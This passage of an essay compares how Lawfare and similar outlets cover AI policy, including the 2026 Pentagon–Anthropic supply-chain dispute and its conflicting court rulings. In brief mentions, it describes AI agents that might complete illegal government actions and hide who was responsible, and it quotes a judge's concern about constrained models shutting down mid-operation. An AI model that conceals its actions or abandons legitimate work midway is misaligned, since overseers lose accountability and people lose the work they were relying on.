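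DiNapoli finds few legal limits on such a system. Most rules on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which do not necessarily bind the president. The Fourth Amendment would still restrict the data the system could use, and the Presidential Records Act might require the White House to keep the system's prompts and answers. He also asks whether a president who always followed the model's advice would be giving away duties that only a president may perform.

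He calls the system inevitable because company bosses and federal staff already use AI for advice. That is good evidence that presidents will consult AI, but weaker evidence that AI will transform their power. Even with better information, Eisenhower would still have had Truman's problem of getting the bureaucracy to act.

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026), the next Lawfare article on the subject, returned to the bureaucracy. Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter lead research and management at the Institute for Law & AI, where Bullock also works. They and Rozenshtein point out that human officials can refuse an unlawful order or leak it to the press, partly because a later administration might prosecute them for obeying. AI agents would do neither by default. They might also finish an illegal action before a court could stop it, and conceal which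 agency was responsible.

The article is a research agenda, so it consists mostly of questions. Could designers make government AI report abuses to Congress, or comply automatically with court orders? Should citizens be able to sue for damages when it violates their rights? The three disagree about how much government work AI should do, though none wants to exclude it entirely.

That month, O'Keefe (2026) proposed in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* that Congress list "Protected Use Cases", perhaps including criminal investigations, prosecutions and domestic military deployments, and ban advanced AI from them by default. To use a system in one of these areas, the president would send Congress a description of it, its safeguards, its permitted users and its test results. Congress would then negotiate changes and pass an ordinary law approving that system. Officials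 who wilfully broke the ban could face criminal penalties.

O'Keefe compares this with the Senate's confirmation of senior officials. He argues that if one AI system can do the work of a department, its design matters at least as much as who heads the department. Congress can also judge a particular system more easily than it can write rules for every future one. He would exempt narrow AI tools and testing, and give Congress its own office of AI experts.

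O'Keefe acknowledges the objection that Congress is gridlocked. His default ban partly answers it, because an inactive Congress would leave the riskiest systems switched off, whereas now it leaves them unregulated. But Congress would first have to pass the ban, and Rozenshtein's point about the veto applies to that bill too.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 Lawfare's writers wrote about a dispute over the government's power to punish an AI company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance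 of Americans. The bans were only contract terms, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave it three days to accept. If it refused, he said he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. He made the formal determination on 3 March.

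Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) published their legal analysis, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, the day before that determination. Michael Endrias was a law student at Howard University. Two laws allow such designations, and Endrias and Rozenshtein inferred that Hegseth was using Section 3252, a Defense Department purchasing statute, because Hegseth had acted immediately and without notice.

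Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a military system. Endrias and Rozenshtein read this to mean secret, hostile acts, such as hiding a back door in software. The Pentagon knew about Anthropic's restrictions when it signed the contract.

The law's history supported the same conclusion. The Senate committee behind it had worried about foreign threats to a globalised supply chain, and the only publicly reported use of either law was against Acronis, a Swiss company with reported Russian ties. Section 3252 also gives its target no notice or chance to respond. They thought Congress would accept this for foreign adversaries but was unlikely to have intended it for American companies, which have a constitutional right to due process.

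The procedure required Hegseth to find in writing that excluding Anthropic was necessary and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Endrias and Rozenshtein pointed out that he could have let the contract end. The claim of necessity was also hard to reconcile with his plan to keep using Claude for six months, or his threat days earlier to compel Anthropic to supply it.

They considered the order to contractors even weaker. Section 3252 lets the Pentagon control its own purchases and some subcontracts, but Hegseth had banned contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Amazon and Google, both large military contractors, supply the computing that Anthropic runs on. When Congress wanted comparable restrictions on Huawei, it passed a law.

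Section 3252 also appears to prevent courts from reviewing a designation. They argued that courts can still hear constitutional claims, and that the bar applies only when the government keeps its reasons secret. Hegseth had publicly accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal", and this would also help the company show that the official reasons were a pretext. They concluded that the government's position was "close to untenable".

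### What the courts decided

Hegseth had in fact used both laws. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, or FASCSA. Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, and the results conflict:

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
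| Decision | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Court's view of the motive | Retaliation for criticising the government | Refusal of an essential contract term |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin accepted most of what Endrias and Rozenshtein had argued. She found that Section 3252 is aimed at covert acts, not open disagreements over a contract, and that Hegseth had not seriously considered milder measures. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for the order to contractors. Endrias and Rozenshtein had expected the procedural errors to be fixable, but Lin treated them as serious. The risk assessment came from Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, when it should have come from the Pentagon's intelligence chief. A day after the designation, Michael told the company that they were "very close" to a deal.

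Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order to all agencies violated the separation of powers, because the company had barely argued it. She still blocked agencies from carrying out the order because she considered it retaliation against protected speech. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

The prediction failed in Washington. Endrias and Rozenshtein had described FASCSA as the slower law, with 30 days' notice and a chance to respond. They had not discussed the possibility that the Pentagon would claim urgency and skip the advance notice, which it did. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length, the judges found any error harmless because Anthropic was able to respond later. They had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of Section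 3252, but FASCSA's definition is broader, so the argument about the word "adversary" succeeded only under Section 3252, which contains the word.

The D.C. Circuit's majority also made the strongest case for the government. FASCSA covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as intended, and the majority held that good motives are no defence. Anthropic had no way to switch off Claude remotely, but it shapes the behaviour of every new version, and the military can't keep using old versions forever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

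Anthropic's lawyer had told the judges in May that the Pentagon could simply stop buying Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The majority answered that contractors use Claude too, and that checking every use would be slow and uncertain. This is a better reply than Endrias and Rozenshtein anticipated. They had conceded that a supplier who can restrict military uses creates "a single point of failure", but gave the point only one short paragraph.

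The majority's reasoning has a weakness, however, because every AI developer shapes its new models, so a risk based on updates applies to Anthropic's competitors as well. Lin noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. Anthropic differed from its competitors in refusing to accept the Pentagon's terms. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that the next supplier would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

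The courts' disagreement over motive is harder to settle. Hegseth's ultimatum was about a contract term, which suggests that Anthropic could have avoided the designation by accepting it, whatever the company had said in public. But a contract dispute does not explain why Hegseth tried to cut the company off from business unrelated to the military.

Rozenshtein filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit on 13 March, eleven days after his Lawfare article about the case, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Dean Ball, his co-author on preemption, joined a separate brief on the same side. Rozenshtein's brief is relevant context for anything he now writes about the case.

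On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published in Lawfare in November, Morse (2026) wrote that the court probably would, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The FASCSA designation remains in force for now.

### Export controls and unofficial licences

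A Lawfare article, "A Kill Switch for Frontier AI", found the June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic's model legally plausible but the facts behind it unclear. This verdict is much more cautious than the one on the Pentagon's designation. Export-control law gives a president more latitude, since officials have wide discretion over technology that could reach foreign adversaries. Congress has also exempted decisions under the main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, from the ordinary judicial review that Anthropic used in San Francisco. A company can still bring constitutional claims, but they are harder to win when the facts are unclear.

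By October Lawfare was covering de facto licensing, in which developers need the administration's approval in practice even though Congress has passed no licensing law. Informal approval may lack the published criteria and route of appeal that a formal licensing system would normally have, and a company that wants to stay on good terms with the government has little reason to sue. The D.C. Circuit's decision adds to the pressure on developers that sell to the military or its contractors, because they can now lose that business if they refuse the Pentagon's terms.

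## How Lawfare differs from other outlets on AI policy

Lawfare is one of several American non-profit outlets where outside experts write about AI policy. Just Security is the most similar, with the same mix of law and national security. Tech Policy Press covers technology and democracy, and AI Frontiers publishes essays on AI's risks and effects.

### Who publishes and pays for them

Tech Policy Press states its politics more openly than Lawfare does. It aims "to advance a pro-democracy movement in tech and tech policy", and its main concerns include concentrated power, elections, privacy and racism. Its contributors include journalists, lawyers, technologists and advocates, and it publishes reporting as well as analysis and opinion.

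Tech Policy Press's founders, Justin Hendrix and Bryan Jones, provided most of its early money. The site now lists its donors by year, and the 2025 list consists of the MacArthur, Knight and Ford foundations, Reset.tech, the Omidyar Network and the search company DuckDuckGo. According to the MacArthur Foundation's grant page, the foundation awarded the site another $600,000 over three years in 2026, as it expanded its work on AI. Tech Policy Press also warns readers that some of its contributors work for organisations that share its funders. Lawfare says much less about money when it describes its AI Research Program.

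Just Security started in 2013 and is based at New York University's law school. It aims to promote "principled and pragmatic solutions" for decision-makers in the United States and abroad, according to its profile on a jobs site, Idealist's *Just Security*. Its authors are former officials, academics, civil society lawyers and people directly affected by security policies. The law school's Reiss Center on Law and Security hosts the site, but the center's *Just Security* page describes it as editorially independent of the center. The authors are unpaid, and the university collects donations to cover staff and production, according to Just Security's appeal *Meet the Moment*. The appeal names no large donors.

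AI Frontiers calls itself a platform for "expert dialogue and debate" and invites specialists from many fields. The Center for AI Safety launched it in April 2025 and funds it. Dan Hendrycks, who founded and directs the center, is also the editor in chief, as the site's *Dan Hendrycks* page discloses. He publishes his own arguments there, including a defence of his theory of how states could deter each other over AI and an attack on utilitarians at AI companies. At Lawfare, Wittes also writes a column in the publication he edits, but he does not run the organisation that funds it.

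### Four outlets and one dispute

The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute is useful for comparison because three of the four outlets covered it quickly. Lawfare began with a legal analysis, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), published on 25 February, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum. The article examined the threat to compel the company to supply Claude. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, lets the president put government orders ahead of other customers'. It also lets him force companies to accept contracts and allocate their goods and services on conditions he chooses, a broader power that courts have hardly tested.

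Rozenshtein's answer depended on what the Pentagon wanted. If it wanted Claude without the contractual restrictions, it could argue that this was the same product on different terms, while Anthropic could reply that the restrictions were part of the product. He thought the statute's breadth arguably favoured the government here. If the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards, that would look more like demanding a new product, which the statute does not clearly allow. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment by making the company express values it rejects.

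He compared this with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The government would have a stronger case against Anthropic, because the FBI had relied on a general procedural law, while the Defense Production Act expressly grants a power to compel. But he thought courts might still hesitate to make a company build something so at odds with its product.

Lawfare's coverage became much less detached the following week. On 2 March it published the legal analysis by Endrias and Rozenshtein before noon, and Wittes and Rozenshtein (2026) discussed the designation on *Lawfare Live* that afternoon. By evening they had published a column, *Stand With Anthropic*. They compared Hegseth's actions with the administration's attacks on Harvard, National Public Radio and several law firms, and wrote that it was important for Anthropic not to "capitulate". They also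 examined OpenAI's new Pentagon contract, whose limit on autonomous weapons applied only where law or department policy already required human control. Hegseth could rewrite the policy.

The column is signed opinion, so Lawfare's other contributors may not share its view. But the editor in chief and the research director wrote it, and few articles could come closer to an institutional view. They also expected Anthropic to win in court, which it did in San Francisco but not in Washington.

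Just Security's *The War on Anthropic* gives a broader answer to the same legal question. It argues that the designation had no basis in either supply chain statute and was retaliation for speech. It also argues from the Constitution's ban on bills of attainder, which are laws that declare someone guilty and impose a punishment without a trial. Neither Congress nor the states may pass them, and the article reasons that if the president and Congress cannot punish someone this way together, the president cannot do it alone.

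That argument is ambitious, because the Constitution's two bans on attainder are written as limits on legislation, and Hegseth's order was not legislation. The article also leaves a gap by naming both statutes but testing Anthropic only against the definition in Section 3252. The government later won under the other statute, FASCSA. Endrias and Rozenshtein had also concentrated on Section 3252, so neither outlet prepared its readers well for that decision.

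Tech Policy Press spent more time on what the Pentagon might do with Claude. In *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice and Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations as Hegseth's deadline passed. Toh described several ways the military could end up analysing Americans' data. It may collect their messages while monitoring foreigners, or buy records from data brokers that do not separate Americans' data from other people's. The National Security Agency, which collects intelligence on a large scale, is also part of the Defense Department.

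Duffy pointed out that the government can buy and combine much of this data legally. If she is right, a promise to use Claude only for lawful purposes would not rule out mass surveillance, even if a court struck down the designation. She also doubted that Anthropic could tell whether its model was being used this way. Both guests wanted Congress to act. Toh noted that Congress had recently required the Pentagon to report any waiver of its safeguards on autonomous weapons, which he called "the bare minimum".

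Rozenshtein ended his Lawfare article by blaming Congress for failing to set rules on military AI, and he had argued the week before that it should set them. Lawfare and Tech Policy Press differ mostly in emphasis. The titles on Tech Policy Press' *National Security* page suggest a wider range of questions, with one article on "the Limits of Corporate Ethics" and another on the surveillance of non-Americans. Anthropic's restriction protected only Americans, a limit that neither Rozenshtein's article nor his column with Wittes discusses.

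AI Frontiers is less useful for comparing coverage of a single legal fight. Hendrycks's essays there deal with longer-term questions, such as how to hold AI agents accountable and whether researchers can understand a model by studying its internal mechanisms.

### Rules for authors

Just Security and Tech Policy Press both have stricter rules than Lawfare on disclosing AI use and authors' interests:

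| | Lawfare | Just Security | Tech Policy Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written text | Rejects articles that AI "primarily authored", but allows help with drafting | Authors must write the text themselves | Rejects articles that are "substantially or completely" AI-written, but allows help with composing |
| Telling editors or readers about AI use | Required only when an author relies on AI output as evidence | Authors tell editors about significant use, and readers where applicable | Authors tell editors |
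| Authors' interests | No rule in its editorial guidelines | Authors disclose in the article any involvement in the case or report they discuss, and tell editors about other conflicts | Authors disclose relevant affiliations and funding in the article or to editors |

Just Security has the strictest AI rule, since it does not accept articles written by a model even when the author discloses it. It may also automatically reject further work from authors who repeatedly misuse AI. Tech Policy Press admits that it cannot always detect AI drafting and has to trust its contributors. Authors only have to tell its editors about AI use, so readers may not learn about it. AI Frontiers' call for submissions, *Publish an Article*, concentrates on clarity and suggests that authors first explain their idea in person to someone outside their field.

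Lawfare may still ask authors about conflicts of interest privately, but Rozenshtein's case shows why a written rule would help. He now works at Anthropic and is on leave from the University of Minnesota, according to Lawfare's *Alan Z. Rozenshtein* page. When he wrote for Lawfare in June about the export order against Anthropic, his biography there still described him as a Minnesota professor and Lawfare's research director. There is no sign that he worked for Anthropic when he wrote about its dispute with the Pentagon.

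Lawfare's biographies change after publication, which can confuse readers about an author's affiliation at the time. The notice for the March discussion between Wittes and Rozenshtein now lists Rozenshtein's job title at Anthropic, so a reader could conclude that he already worked there when he discussed the company's case. Just Security also uses one biography for all of an author's articles, but it tells authors to disclose relevant connections in the article itself or in an editor's note. Under that rule, Rozenshtein would have had to mention his court brief supporting Anthropic in anything he wrote about the Pentagon case after 13 March.

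### How advocates use Lawfare

Much of Lawfare's AI debate comes from people whose employers want lawmakers to adopt particular policies. Thierer, who co-wrote "1,000 AI Bills", works for R Street, which supports preemption. R Street also promoted his later appearance on *Scaling Laws* on its site. Bullock and O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI have argued in Lawfare for federal oversight of frontier developers and for limits on the government's own AI.

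The institute also republishes Lawfare's work. It reposted Rozenshtein's Defense Production Act article as its own "Commentary", with a note that Lawfare had published it first. The article cites Bullock twice as an expert on the statute. The institute lists Rozenshtein as a senior research affiliate, and at least three of the five recent publications on its *Prof Alan Z. Rozenshtein* page first appeared in Lawfare. Reposting gives the institute articles edited by a well-known publication, and gives Lawfare specialist authors and more readers. But a legislator's aide who finds an article in both places and misses the note could think that two sources had made the argument independently.

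Lawfare's role differs from an institute's. R Street employs Thierer partly to argue for lighter regulation, so readers can reasonably treat his work as part of R Street's programme. Lawfare has published both Thierer and Bullock, who disagree about preemption, so neither man's view can be attributed to it. Publishing both sides does not make Lawfare neutral, because its editors decide who gets to reply and what the reply includes. Its version of the state legislators' letter, for example, left out their direct answer to Frazier and Thierer.

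Both groups also have allies inside Lawfare. Thierer co-wrote with senior editor Frazier, and O'Keefe co-wrote with Rozenshtein. The Institute for Law & AI has the closer connection, since Frazier was a research fellow there and Rozenshtein is now an affiliate.

The other outlets draw on many of the same people. Frazier has written for Just Security, and Simon Goldstein, who co-wrote Lawfare's article on a slowdown deal with China, is a senior editor at AI Frontiers.

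### Does Lawfare lean one way?

The main evidence that Lawfare leans towards innovation is Frazier's articles in favour of preemption and his free-market affiliations. Ball and Rozenshtein's 2024 article on preemption also supports this view.

There is about as much evidence that Lawfare leans towards safety regulation. Bullock wrote two of the most detailed articles on preemption and opposed broad versions of it in both. Salib and Goldstein want a slowdown. Lawfare also took two fellows from Tarbell, whose donors worry about catastrophic risk.

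Frazier's own podcast complicates the first case. In an August 2026 episode published by Lawfare, he interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, about *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at everything. Kokotajlo's group assumes that developers would otherwise build it in about 2030, and its scenario delays it until 2040. Kokotajlo ranked loss of control as the greatest danger, ahead of concentrated power and a third world war. Frazier called loss of control "a grave concern" and said he would assign the scenario to his students. But he mostly praised its method of working through a policy year by year, which doesn't imply that he supports a ten-year delay.

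I'd say the evidence is strongest for a shared preference for lawful process.

 

Ball and Bullock disagree about what the states may do, but both want Congress to write the rules. Wittes and Rozenshtein defended Anthropic, arguing that the law must restrain presidents. In June Rozenshtein called the export order "a standardless export letter", and Bullock thought it showed officials improvising.

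Other outlets share this preference. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, an essay co-published with Tech Policy Press, criticised the same order as ad hoc. It quotes Ball, who found the order "baffling", and Thierer, who thought it politicised AI even though he blamed Anthropic for inviting tighter controls. Evidently, people who disagree about regulation can agree that officials should not improvise it case by case. The essay also asked whether allies could still rely on American AI, which is more a question of foreign policy than of law.

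The March column and Rozenshtein's later job could also suggest that Lawfare leans towards Anthropic. But Wittes and Rozenshtein defended the company in that column for the same reasons they gave for defending universities and law firms, which counts against such a lean. A week earlier, Rozenshtein had also written that the government had the stronger side of an important argument about the Defense Production Act.

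The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a blog written mainly by libertarian and conservative law professors, recommended that article to its readers and asked them to suggest contrary views that were "also credible". The recommendation praises one piece of legal analysis but doesn't show whether Lawfare's AI coverage as a whole is balanced.

All of these inferences are weak because they rely on a few prominent articles, most about disputes in which the authors were bound to take sides. An author's employer is also poor evidence of what an article argues, and nobody outside Lawfare can see which submissions its editors rejected. A fair test would classify the recommendations in every AI article from a fixed period without looking at the authors' names. It would do the same for Just Security and Tech Policy Press, since a lean that all three share may only reflect who writes about AI policy.
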